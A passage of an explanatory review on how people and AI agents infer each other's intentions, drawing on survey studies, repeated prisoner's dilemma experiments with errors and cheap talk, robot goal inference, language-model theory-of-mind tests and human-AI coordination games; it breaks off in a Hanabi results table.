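Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, compared intentions and perceptions on a much larger scale. They surveyed more than 16,000 Facebook users about public comments. Of these, 9,174 rated their own intentions in a comment they had written, and 7,129 rated someone else's intentions in a comment they had replied to. The ratings ran from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("definitely"). A fact here means any claim that evidence could settle, even a false one.

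| Goal | Writers' average rating | Repliers' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Seeking opinions | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Seeking facts | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Repliers saw all three of these goals more often than writers reported having them, but did not overestimate how often writers were trying to share facts.

Some of the difference may come from uncertainty. Repliers chose middling answers more often than writers did, especially for the two goals that involve seeking something. If most writers answer "not at all" and unsure repliers answer "somewhat", the repliers' average will be higher even if they have no bias towards seeing questions. The best evidence of a real bias is the result for sharing opinions, which uncertainty can't explain in the same way because the repliers' average there is further from the middle of the scale than the writers'.

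Too few people responded to this survey for the researchers to pair reports from the same conversation, so writers and repliers described different comments. If writers meant 50 of 100 comments as opinions and repliers took 50 to be opinions, the averages would match even if the repliers had picked the wrong 50. The survey can therefore detect a bias that many readers share, but it can't show how many comments they misread.

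Phrases such as "I believe" gave readers a useful clue, since they were associated with sharing an opinion in both surveys. Phrases such as "in fact" were associated with writers' intention to share a fact, but only very weakly (0.06 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match). Repliers were no more likely to think that comments with these phrases were factual, though they lost little by ignoring such a weak clue.

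Chang and colleagues also trained language-processing programs to predict writers' goals from the text. A program trained on repliers' reports was 3.4% worse at this, on average, than one trained on writers' own reports. The difference is small, but it matters because developers usually train such programs on labels from third parties, who can record only how a comment looks to them. A program trained this way may learn readers' biases along with their insights, and testing it against other readers' labels won't reveal the problem.

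Misreading a fact as an opinion may also lead to arguments. The researchers used their program to estimate how readers would perceive comments whose writers had meant to share a fact and not an opinion. After controlling for the rudeness of the opening comment and the first reply, a one standard deviation increase in how much a comment looked like an opinion was associated with a 0.30 standard deviation increase in later incivility. Because a program might misread comments differently from a person, six annotators then labelled 330 comments. Conversations had a median incivility score of 0.09 when the annotators considered the opening comment an opinion and 0.07 when they considered it a fact.

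Neither test shows that the misreading caused the rudeness, because a bitterly disputed subject may both make a claim look like an opinion and start a fight. The 330 annotations are also third-party judgements, so they don't record what the people in the conversation thought.

Kruger (2006) argues that people who tease tend to see it as innocent and playful, while their targets see it as much more malicious. Targets are often unaware of the teaser's good intentions, but even those who know about them may object, because actors and observers disagree about how far good intentions excuse bad behaviour. Explaining that a remark was a joke may clear up a misunderstanding, but if the target already knew that and still minds, the teaser needs to apologise.

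### Guessing how a partner works

Partners on a joint project have weeks to get to know each other, so they should misperceive each other less often. Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* with 103 pairs of students who spent a month programming a computer game together. At the beginning, middle and end of the project, each student estimated what percentage of their own programming, and of their partner's, involved AI tools. The students had chosen their own partners, and most pairs already knew each other.

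To interpret a partner's work, students need to know whether she used an AI system. A large amount of tidy code might mean that she is skilled and hard-working or that she let an AI system write it. A student who guesses wrong may give her a task she can't do alone, or may not check her code carefully enough.

Students may interpret the same percentage differently, so the researchers looked at whether the two partners agreed about who relied on AI more. If one student thinks she is the heavier user, her partner should think he is the lighter one. Their scores cancel if they agree, and any remainder is their misalignment. At the start, 24% of pairs were substantially misaligned, compared with 14% at the end. Over the whole project, 49% of pairs became better aligned, 25% became less aligned and 26% stayed the same.

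This kind of agreement doesn't guarantee that either partner is right. Suppose both students report using AI for 40% of their work. One guesses that her partner's figure is 20%, and he guesses that hers is 80%. They agree that she uses it twice as much as he does, so they count as well aligned, although by their own reports they use it equally.

The researchers also asked students what they used AI for, listing activities such as writing tests and finding errors. Across these activities, students' guesses about their partners' AI use had a correlation of only 0.34 with the partners' own reports in the middle of the project and 0.27 near the end. The guesses had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' own AI use, so students were mostly assuming that their partners worked as they did.

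That assumption of similarity can produce correct guesses without any knowledge of the partner. After the researchers adjusted for this, the correlation between guesses and partners' reports fell to 0.16 in the middle of the project and 0.23 near the end, so the students learned a little about each other. Overall accuracy didn't improve, probably because the partners' habits grew less alike over that time, which made the assumption less reliable.

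In the middle of the project, students underestimated how often their partners had AI write an entire feature and overestimated how often their partners asked it about programming principles. If students were reluctant to admit having AI write entire features, the true underestimate would be larger than the measured one. By the end of the project, neither bias could be distinguished from chance.

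Pairs who were more misaligned at the start tended to get lower marks, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). The association was much stronger among pairs who had done badly on an earlier programming test. For those one standard deviation below average, a 0.2 increase in misalignment went with a mark about 3 points lower, on a project where the average was 95.9. For those one standard deviation above average, marks barely varied with misalignment, perhaps because stronger programmers can judge the code itself, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

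Graf and colleagues do not claim that misalignment lowered the marks. Pairs who talk less might be worse both at guessing each other's habits and at dividing up the work. Misalignment later in the project was not significantly associated with marks. This could be because beliefs matter most while partners are deciding who does what, or because early misalignment is a sign of pairs who were going to struggle anyway.

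### What two reports leave out

Asking both sides is more reliable for impressions than for intentions. Nobody knows better than the seller how an offer struck him, but people can forget their intentions, reinterpret them or prefer not to admit them. Suppose a buyer bluffs that she has a cheaper offer elsewhere, and the supplier correctly takes it for a bluff. If she later tells a researcher that she was sincere, comparing their reports will wrongly show that the supplier misread her.

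Forgetting may be the smallest of these problems. In the Facebook survey, people's answers were almost unrelated to how long ago they had written the comment or reply. This doesn't show that the reports were accurate, because a person who misremembers her motives after an hour may misremember them the same way after a month.

Two reports also can't show which side made the error. Outsiders can help, as they did with the crossed conversations, because if they read the behaviour well, the necessary information was there. If they fail too, the behaviour may contain too little information, as it apparently does with listening, or everyone may share the same bias.

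### Which repairs have some support

Asking observers to speak up when they are unsure can reduce misunderstandings only if they know when they are likely to be wrong, and people are bad at that. In *Mind-Reading and Metacognition*, Ames and Kammrath found that people's opinion of their own ability to infer intentions and emotions had little or no relation to their actual ability. The worst performers radically overestimated themselves. A negotiator's claim to be good at reading people is therefore almost no reason for her firm to rely on her readings.

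Feedback seems to work better. Payne, Bird and Catmur's *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* builds on earlier findings that people are less accurate about the views of people outside their own group and don't realise it. Its two experiments, with 142 and 90 participants, gave people feedback on how accurate their inferences were. According to the title, this improved both their accuracy and their awareness of it. Negotiators rarely get such feedback, because the other side seldom tells them afterwards what it really wanted.

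Merely spending time together is less promising. The students in the programming course had to work side by side in at least two supervised sessions, yet a quarter of the pairs became worse aligned over the month. Graf and colleagues suggest showing partners each other's AI use, for example through a shared history of prompts or notes in the code, but leave open whether this would improve teamwork. It would at least give partners some direct evidence of how the other used AI, so they wouldn't have to rely only on what they can infer from the finished code.

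People can also check during the conversation, but they often avoid it. Galantucci and Roberts point out that stopping to correct a misunderstanding can have social drawbacks, so a person may let an odd remark pass to keep the conversation pleasant. A mediator could spare both sides the embarrassment by asking each privately, after every round, what they had meant and what they thought the other side wanted. If both had agreed to share their answers, the mediator could then tell them where the answers didn't match. An AI system could do this cheaply enough for small deals, though bargainers who wanted to hide their goals would have good reason to lie.

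## Repeated games in which actions sometimes go wrong

Experimental economists can find out which action a person intended without asking, by having people play games on computers. The software records the action each player chooses, and chance then sometimes changes what happens. The record is a good ground truth because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But it doesn't show whether the player acted out of greed or a wish to punish.

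The usual game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player more than that, for example 8. Defecting changes neither player's score. Two cooperators earn 6 points each and two defectors earn 0, but whatever the other player does, a player earns 2 points more in that round by defecting. In a single round, a selfish player therefore has no reason to cooperate. Over many rounds, cooperating may earn a selfish player more, because each player can respond to what the other did before.

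An execution error is a chance event that turns an intended action into a different one. For example, a supplier's lorry might break down on the way to a customer. The customer sees only that the parts are late, and has to decide whether the supplier meant to deliver them on time. In most of the repeated-game experiments below, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8, and the players knew this.

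### What one defection reveals

Suppose a player thinks beforehand that her partner will intend to cooperate with probability p. If she then sees him defect, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it was an accident:

P(intended to cooperate | defected) = (p × 1/8) ÷ (p × 1/8 + (1 − p) × 7/8)

| Chance of a cooperative intention, beforehand | After one defection | After two defections in a row |
|---|---|---|
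| 50% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 80% | 36% | 8% |
| 95% | 73% | 28% |

Each defection divides the odds of a cooperative intention by seven. The last column applies only if the partner intended the same thing in both rounds.

A customer who was 95% sure of her supplier should still think a single late delivery was probably an accident, while a customer who was only 80% sure should think it probably wasn't. Even the more trusting customer should change her mind after a second late delivery.

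A defection is stronger evidence of intent when errors are rarer. If the error rate were 1/16, the 73% in the table would fall to 56%. An unreliable haulage firm therefore makes it harder to recognise both a dishonest supplier and an honest one.

### When players can see the intention

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested what happens when players don't have to guess what their partner intended to do. In some sessions, a computer sometimes changed players' choices, and players saw both their partner's choice and the resulting action. In a second set of sessions, they saw only the resulting action, and in a third, the computer never changed anything. The analysis covers 338 people at a Harvard laboratory, of whom 128 were new and the rest had taken part in an earlier study by the same researchers.

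After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average before players got new partners. Cooperating gave the other player either 3 points or 8, for a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 or 4. These are the cooperation rates in the last four games of each session, after people had had time to learn:

| Benefit-cost ratio | Errors, intentions shown | No errors | Errors, intentions hidden |
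|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 4 | 75% | 78% | 59% |

Showing intentions brought cooperation back to about the level without errors. At the lower ratio, cooperation was 60% with intentions shown and 49% without errors, but with only 44 people in each condition, Rand and colleagues treat these rates as roughly equal.

The comparison with hidden intentions is a little less clean than in a fully randomised experiment, because those sessions all came from the earlier study, which paired players differently. Rand and colleagues cite a review of many such experiments in which the pairing method made no difference to cooperation, so the difference in pairing probably doesn't explain gaps of 16 and 28 percentage points.

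Tit for tat shows why hidden intentions do so much damage. Suppose two players start by cooperating and then copy each other's last action, but one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error interrupts them. While this lasts, each earns half as much on average as two cooperators would. The chance that either player cooperates in round t is

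1/2 + 1/2 × (3/4)ᵗ

If two players copy each other's previous actions, each has an 87.5% chance of cooperating in the first round, 55% in the eighth and close to 50% late in a long game, although neither wanted to be the first to defect. If they copied each other's intentions instead, both would always intend to cooperate, and each would have an 87.5% chance of doing so in every round.

The theory of repeated games supports the same conclusion. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. With a ratio of 1.5 and hidden intentions, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. If players can see each other's intentions, cooperation is also an equilibrium, because they can punish deliberate defections without punishing accidents.

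### Who ignored the outcome and who didn't

To find out how people used the information, Rand and colleagues fitted 17 strategies to the players' choices and estimated how common each one was. When intentions were visible, strategies that ignored outcomes made up 77% of the total at the lower ratio and 69% at the higher one. These figures include people who always defected (18% and 10%) and so ignored intentions as well. Only a little over half of the players responded to intentions alone.

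In a simpler count that doesn't depend on the list of strategies, the player's next choice matched the partner's intention 82% of the time when the partner's intention and action differed.

At the lower ratio, about 15% of players were "punitive". They held even accidental defections against a partner and gave no credit for accidental cooperation by a partner who had meant to defect, though they waited for two bad rounds in a row before retaliating. At the higher ratio, about 19% were "tolerant". They retaliated only against partners who had both meant to defect and done so, and therefore not when the computer had reversed a partner's choice to defect.

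The evidence for the punitive group is stronger. At the lower ratio, players were clearly less likely to cooperate after an accidental defection than after a successful attempt to cooperate. At the higher ratio, they cooperated after 36% of accidental acts of cooperation and 28% of deliberate defections, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for the seemingly irrational choice to punish someone for an accident. Some people may dislike earning less than their partner, whatever the cause. Others may worry that their partner expects retaliation and so will defect first. For example, a customer may know that a supplier whose lorry broke down meant well, but not be sure he realises she knows this.

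The estimated share of players who considered both intentions and outcomes rose over the session, from 9% to 19% at the lower ratio and from 4% to 19% at the higher one, so experience didn't teach people to ignore outcomes. These players' strategies earned about as much as the best ones.

How someone describes an error also affects how deliberate it seems. In a follow-up with 96 people online, the researchers described the same random process either as an error in carrying out a choice or as a lottery that followed from the choice. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated a bad result as less intentional when the process was described as an error (2.27) than as a lottery (3.33). A late delivery might therefore seem less deliberate if the supplier says "we dispatched it on Monday and the lorry broke down" than if they say "deliveries sometimes arrive late", even if both are true.

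### The benefit of the doubt

In most real dealings, intentions stay hidden. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people cope, and supplied the earlier sessions for the comparison above. They measured leniency by how often a player kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness by how often a player who had retaliated went back to cooperating in the next round. With a benefit-cost ratio of 4, the results were:

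| Error rate | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many players explained in a questionnaire that they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection, and defected themselves only after two or three. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a trusting player should expect one defection to be an accident but not two. Waiting for a second defection also requires remembering more than the previous round. At this ratio, 43% of the cooperative strategies people used relied on no more than the previous round when intentions were hidden, compared with 81% when Rand and colleagues revealed them. People apparently kept track of the past largely to work out what their partner was trying to do.

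Players were more lenient with an error rate of 1/16 than with 1/8, which is surprising because a defection is stronger evidence of bad intent when errors are rarer. The difference may be due to chance, but greater trust at the lower error rate could also explain it. If players had used the overall cooperation rates as their starting beliefs, they would have put the chance that a defection was an accident at 23% with the lower error rate and 17% with the higher.

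Leniency also depends on how much players can gain from cooperating. With an error rate of 1/8, players were lenient 63% to 67% of the time at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. At a ratio of 1.5, they were lenient only 29% of the time according to the paper's table, or 17% according to its text. This makes sense, since players lose less from an unnecessary fight when cooperation is worth less.

Rand and colleagues estimate that, when intentions were hidden and the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation was 4, a player who waited for two defections in a row before retaliating once would earn 29.6 points per game, compared with 24.0 for one who never cooperated again after a single defection and 21.0 for one who always defected. At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting earned the most.

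But partners can exploit leniency. A partner who knows that someone will overlook a single defection can defect in every other round and face retaliation only when an error produces two defections in a row. For example, if a customer always excuses one late delivery, the supplier may start delivering late every second time.

An observer should also be careful about inferring motives from leniency. Fudenberg and colleagues had players divide money with a stranger at the end of the session and answer questions about their attitudes, and conclude that leniency and forgiveness came more from strategy than from concern for others. Someone who overlooks a mistake may have calculated that a quarrel would leave them worse off.

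Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

### Saying what one meant

Suppliers usually can't show customers a record of their intentions, but they can say what they meant to do. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether saying so is enough. They had 312 people in Nottingham play the game with hidden intentions, an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 or 2. In half of the sessions, players had to accompany each action with a message stating which action they had chosen. The computer sometimes reversed the action but never the message.

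The messages were cheap talk: they cost nothing to send and did not commit the sender to anything. A player could choose to defect, then claim to have chosen cooperation and blame the computer.

| Benefit-cost ratio | Intended to cooperate | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | First round | 39% | 28% |
| 1.5 | All rounds | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | First round | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | All rounds | 33% | 44% |

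Messages increased cooperation at the higher ratio. At the lower ratio, they don't seem to have helped and may have done some harm. Arechar and colleagues conclude that messages reduced cooperation there, perhaps by making players suspicious of each other, but the evidence is weak. If messages had no effect, a difference at least as large as the first-round difference would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and one at least as large as the overall difference about 31% of the time.

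Messages truthfully reported the sender's choice 78% of the time at the higher ratio and 68% at the lower one, though almost every player lied at least once. Cooperators have nothing to hide, so defectors' honesty matters more to an observer. Players who chose to defect admitted it about 60% of the time at both ratios, but less than half the time when it was their first defection against that partner.

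An observer most needs the truth when a partner defects and claims to have intended to cooperate. Most of these claims were false, as only 24% of such defections were accidents at the higher ratio and 8% at the lower one. The claims were still informative, because a defection was more than twice as likely to be an accident when the player claimed it was. Based on how often players intended to cooperate, accidents would have made up only about 10% of all defections at the higher ratio and 4% at the lower one.

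Players seem to have understood this fairly well. They gave a partner's excuse some weight, but much less once the partner had used it twice. At the higher ratio, if a partner had cooperated in one round and then defected with an excuse, players cooperated 52% of the time in the next round. They cooperated 29% of the time if the partner had admitted the defection, and 16% if the partner had defected twice in a row with the same excuse.

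Players also trusted messages less than people trust a verified record. When a partner's message and action differed, the player's next choice matched the message in 34% of cases, compared with 82% that matched a visible intention in the experiment by Rand and colleagues. The experiments used different people and partly different payoffs, but the gap is large.

At the lower ratio, people who usually opened a game by defecting and claiming to have cooperated also earned more, averaging 0.43 per round compared with 0.24 for everyone else. At the higher ratio, those who usually opened with honest cooperation did best, earning 0.95 compared with 0.85. Messages therefore helped most where people already had a selfish reason to cooperate and mainly needed reassurance that their partner would too.

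The size of the benefit is hard to generalise. With a ratio of 2 and no messages, the Nottingham players intended to cooperate in 47% of first rounds, while Harvard players in the earlier study cooperated in 75%. This difference is larger than the effect of the messages, and Arechar and colleagues suggest that it may come from who took part or from how long the games happened to last.

The effects of visible intentions and messages differed most at a ratio of 1.5, where visible intentions nearly doubled cooperation and messages did not increase it. A supplier with thin margins who wants credit for his good intentions would therefore do better to share the haulier's dispatch records than to write an apology.

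### When chance makes the offer

People care about intentions even when they will never meet again. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that people accepted unequal offers more often when a computer had generated them at random than when another participant had made them.

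At least some of the people who rejected unequal offers were responding to the proposer's choice to make them, because someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and someone who cared only about equality would judge a split the same way however it came about. The other offers a proposer could have made also matter. Brandts and Solà varied these in 2001, which changes what responders can infer about the proposer from the same offer.

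Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, used a game in which one player can give to or take from another, who can then reward or punish the first. Intentions affected both how people repaid kindness and how they punished unkindness. The results fit models in which people care about both intentions and the final division of money, but not models that include only one of the two.

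More recent evidence also suggests that people still resent unequal offers that nobody intended. Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023), in *When Fairness Matters*, had either a participant or a lottery determine the offer in an ultimatum game. People were more likely to reject unequal offers than equal ones in every condition, including when the lottery determined the offer.

Outcomes seem to matter more in single encounters than in repeated games. Rand and colleagues point to an experiment by Charness and Levine in which 59% of people rewarded a partner whose good intention led to a good outcome, but only 28% did when bad luck led to a bad outcome despite the good intention. In a similar experiment by Cushman and others, nobody responded to intentions alone.

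One explanation is that knowing a partner's intentions helps to predict what they will do next, which is useful in a long relationship. In a single encounter there is no next time, so a purely selfish player would ignore intentions. Rand and colleagues suggest that people who still respond to them are applying a habit from repeated dealings. A supplier may therefore react mostly to the price when a tourist makes an offer, but care more about the reason for the offer when it comes from a regular customer.

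An AI agent's offer falls somewhere between a person's choice and a lottery. Perhaps nobody at the firm chose the exact figure, but someone chose the agent's instructions, so a recipient could reasonably blame the firm for a low offer even if nobody there had seen it.

### Language model agents and errors

All of these experiments used human players, so the results are only a starting point for predicting how language model agents would treat each other's mistakes. A model's training data may include descriptions of tit for tat and its variants, but we can't infer from that whether the model would use a lenient variant after a partner's delivery failed.

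The same game would be a good test for AI agents. The agent's intended action is the move it submits before the computer changes it, so a researcher doesn't have to decide whether to believe the agent's reasoning text. Running the game with intentions shown, with intentions hidden, and without errors would separate two problems that can both make an agent retaliate against accidents. An agent that does so only when intentions are hidden is misjudging what its partner meant to do. One that retaliates even when it can see that its partner meant to cooperate is either punitive or ignoring that information.

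The researcher should also vary the error rate and the wording of the instructions. If an agent retaliates just as quickly when it knows that one action in eight goes wrong as when it knows that none do, it isn't making the calculation described at the start of this section. If its behaviour changes when the instructions say "defect" instead of "choose B", a cooperation rate measured with one wording is weak evidence of how it would treat a business partner.

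Errors could do more damage between agents than between people, because software can play far more rounds. If two agents both used tit for tat and errors sometimes occurred, they would end up cooperating only half of the time in a long game. Rarer errors would only delay this. Their firms could reduce the damage by having both agents wait for a second failure before retaliating, or by letting each agent check the other's orders in a log that neither can edit. An agent's assurance that it had meant to deliver would be weaker evidence, since it loses nothing by sending the same sentence after every failure.

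## Experiments in which people and AI agents work together

When a person and an AI agent share a job such as laying a table, they have more options than players in a repeated game with two moves, and each has to work out which part of the job the other is about to do. An agent can be good at inferring people's goals and still move in ways that people can't interpret, so experiments need to test separately how well each infers the other's intentions.

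### Robots that predict their partner's next goal

If a robot can tell early that its partner is going for the plates, it can fetch the glasses. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested how much such predictions help. Each participant moved a cartoon figure around a screen by clicking on one task after another, while a robot figure worked on the other tasks. Some tasks needed one partner and others needed both at once.

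Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot made a plan at the start and changed it only if the plan became unworkable. The reactive robot made a new plan whenever the person reached a task. The predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, it was told which task the person had clicked on. For the others, it used inverse planning to infer the task from the path of the person's figure.

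Across the 196 participants, teams finished 0.52 seconds sooner with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. The predictive robot saved another 0.69 seconds when it knew the goal and 0.47 seconds when it had to infer it. Partners went for the same one-person task 18% of the time with the fixed robot, 15% with the reactive one and 9% with the one that inferred goals. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the robot that inferred goals 0.91 points higher than the reactive one.

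That robot was wrong about the person's goal 27% of the time. Its mistakes did little harm because it revised its guess at every step, so it could soon turn round if it set off towards the wrong task. A buying agent that misjudges a supplier's priorities and signs a contract can't correct its mistake so easily.

The click is very reliable evidence of the person's goal, but a program drew the path. The researchers made it curve because a straight line would have revealed the goal almost at once. The 27% therefore depends partly on the curve they chose, and is weak evidence of how often a robot would misread someone actually walking. The experiment is better evidence that a robot can benefit from predictions that are often wrong, provided it keeps checking them.

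### Inferring what an instruction leaves out

Language model agents can combine a person's movements with their words. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this in a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated person walks towards one of the gems and asks the agent for help, often without mentioning everything they need. For example, the person stops at a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" If a yellow door is behind the red one, a helpful agent will bring the yellow key too.

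There were 20 such problems, 12 of them with an incomplete or ambiguous instruction. Three language models attempted all 20, and 52 students attempted ten each. One version of the prompt gave the models the same two worked examples as the students. Another gave the models seven solved examples with the reasoning written out, along with extra rules, including one to infer the gem from the person's movements.

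| | Identified the person's goal | Gave a correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, same examples as students | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, extra help | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, same examples as students | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, extra help | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, same examples as students | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, extra help | 30% | 30% |

Saad and colleagues' conclusion that the two best models matched the students holds only for models with extra help. Models given the same examples as the students did clearly worse. There were 20 problems, each worth five percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the students amounts to about one problem.

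Unlike an agent in a real room, the models didn't have to notice the person's movements, which they received as text with coordinates. But they also couldn't ask which key the person meant. All three models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between the two columns is more likely to remain relevant, because an agent can fail in either of two ways whatever its general ability.

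### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict what those others will do. Most tests of theory of mind in language models consist of questions about a story. In a typical test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the model has to say where Anna will look first.

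Models have done well on many of these tests. Saad and colleagues cite work by Strachan and others in which GPT-4 did better than people at interpreting irony and hints, though not at recognising a faux pas. They also cite Tomer Ullman's finding that trivial changes to the test stories made earlier models fail, which suggests that those models had learned the usual form of the test. Strachan and others point out that people fail some of the altered stories too.

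Correctly identifying a goal doesn't guarantee a suitable action. Given the same examples as the students, GPT-4o identified the goal in ten problems and gave a correct plan in five. If every correct plan depended on identifying the goal, half of GPT-4o's correct inferences led to correct plans, compared with 89% for the students. For DeepSeek-R1, 11 out of 12 did, so its main difficulty was identifying the goal.

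The two problems need different remedies. A firm could ask its buying agent what the supplier cares about most, then check whether the agent's next offer fits its answer. If the agent correctly answers "early payment" and then offers to pay in 90 days, better inference of the supplier's goals won't help. Saad and colleagues also mention a study by Zhang and others in which people and agents shared a workspace. Theory of mind improved understanding but not the team's overall performance.

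### Who goes first

Acting on an inferred intention is harder when both sides are moving. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross the same spot first. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50 points. If they collide, the driver ends up with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

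The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people, then replaced one player with a language model at 6,924 moments in these recordings. The model controlled its figure for two seconds while the other player's figure followed its recorded path. A separate program, trained on the human games, estimated how likely a collision was and how likely the model was to cross first.

Three of the five models made collisions more likely but were no more likely to cross first. A fourth, GPT-5.4-Mini, was safer than people but gave way too often. Telling the models to infer the other player's intention before acting made no significant difference. Telling them to put safety first prevented collisions but made them too cautious.

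Yang and colleagues then compared people's good and bad crossings and identified three features of the good ones. In good crossings, the likely outcome was clear early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the advantage, such as a head start, usually went first. The first feature is close to legibility. When the prompt explained all three, the models generally became safer without becoming overly cautious.

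Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to imitate one of the models under each prompt. The table gives the pair's combined score when these programs played with people. The scores are calculated from the reported ratios, with pairs of people set at 100.

| The prompt behind the program | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Described the task only | roughly 37 |
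| Infer the other player's intention first | 95 |
| Human pairs, for comparison | 100 |
| Put avoiding a collision first | 128 |
| Follow the three features | 143 |

Inferring the other player's intention first seems to have helped a great deal in these live games, though it hadn't in the test with recordings. This may be partly because a person, unlike a recording, can respond to the program's moves. The live programs also imitated only one of the five models.

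Collisions probably explain much of the difference between the scores. A pair loses 250 points for a collision and earns at most 150 for a perfect crossing. A program that only avoided collisions came close to the best score, so most of the "nearly fourfold" improvement that Yang and colleagues report over the basic prompt does not come from subtle social understanding.

The rule about who has the advantage mattered most when a program played against a copy of itself. Without the rule, identical programs tend to make the same choice, so both go or both wait. Similarly, if two firms negotiate through agents that use the same model, each agent could wait for the other to concede first. A rule that treats the agents differently, such as having the seller concede first, could help more than improving their theory of mind.

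Copying good human behaviour did not work as well as using the rules. Programs trained only on the best human crossings did worse than programs trained on a wider range, perhaps because the best crossings included no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

### How well people read AI agents

People seem to be poor at telling what an AI agent is aiming for. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, showed 300 online workers paths of four to eight moves that agents took in a grid towards one of two goals. When the agents took the shortest route or moved as people typically do, participants identified the goal only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

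The researchers then trained agents to be more legible, that is, to make their goals easier to infer from their behaviour. Besides the usual reward for reaching its goal, an agent earned a bonus that increased with the probability that a simulated observer, using inverse planning, assigned to its real goal.

The training depends on what the simulated observer expects. In one version, the observer expected everyone to take the shortest route. In the other, it expected movements like those of 190 people the researchers recorded playing a similar game. A program trained on these recordings correctly predicted 79% of people's next moves, whereas assuming the shortest route predicted only 45%.

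Both kinds of training made the agents' goals easier for participants to identify, and training based on real movements helped more. At least part of the original difficulty therefore came from the agents' behaviour rather than from the participants.

In a related experiment with 200 people, even the better model of the observer correctly predicted which goal a person would name only 58% of the time. People's guesses were so noisy that an agent could make its goal clearer on average and still not know whether a particular person had understood it.

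Making an agent's intentions easy to read is useful only if it affects what the partner does. In their main comparison, Yu and colleagues paired each of 400 people with one of five AI agents in a game where both players had to reach the same type of goal, a star or a triangle, and could not communicate. One agent had trained with a copy of itself, two had trained with varied groups of other agents, and one had trained with a model of how people move. The fifth had trained with a model of people who also infer the agent's goal and adjust their own. It did significantly better than the other four.

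In one layout, the fifth agent first moved up, towards its star, and 10 of 12 participants went to the star too. The agent trained with its own copy first moved down, which didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 participants reached the matching goal. In another layout, most of the agents waited to see where the person was going, and the designs did about equally well. So a first move that makes the agent's goal clear seems to help most when one partner has to commit first and the agent does so.

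Signalling can also fail to help when the partner isn't trying to infer the agent's goal. In simulations with partners who ignored the agent's goal, the fifth design scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the design that modelled only how people move. With simulated partners who did infer its goal, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66. Similarly, a buying agent might gain nothing from a small concession meant to signal goodwill if the supplier's staff look only at the final price.

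### Conventions in a card game

Partners can also use conventions, which are shared habits of interpretation, to give a message or action more than its literal meaning. If a colleague puts a form on your desk with a pen on top, the pen probably means "please sign this".

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured this in the card game Hanabi. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. Together they have to build stacks in order from 1 to 5, and a card that doesn't fit counts as a failed play. A player can spend a turn giving a hint, such as pointing out all of their partner's red cards. The hint literally means only that these cards are red and the others aren't, but experienced partners may take it to mean "play this one now".

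Because the deck is known, it is possible to calculate how risky a play is from the hints' literal content and the visible cards. Suppose a card has eight equally likely identities, only three of which can be played. Its literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. The measure is then

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

When people played with each other, 31.4% of their plays should have failed, judging by the literal content of the hints, but only 5.3% did. This gap of about 26 percentage points should be close to zero over many games if players hint without regard to which cards can be played.

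The researchers also analysed games from a 2017 study in which 228 people each played with one or more of three AI partners. The agent called Outer gave informative hints without considering how the person would interpret them. Intentional chose each hint to prompt a particular next action from the person. Full did this too, and also interpreted the person's hints as signals.

| AI partner | Literal failure probability | People's actual failure rate | Failure rate when people played a card straight after a hint |
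|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 7.6% |

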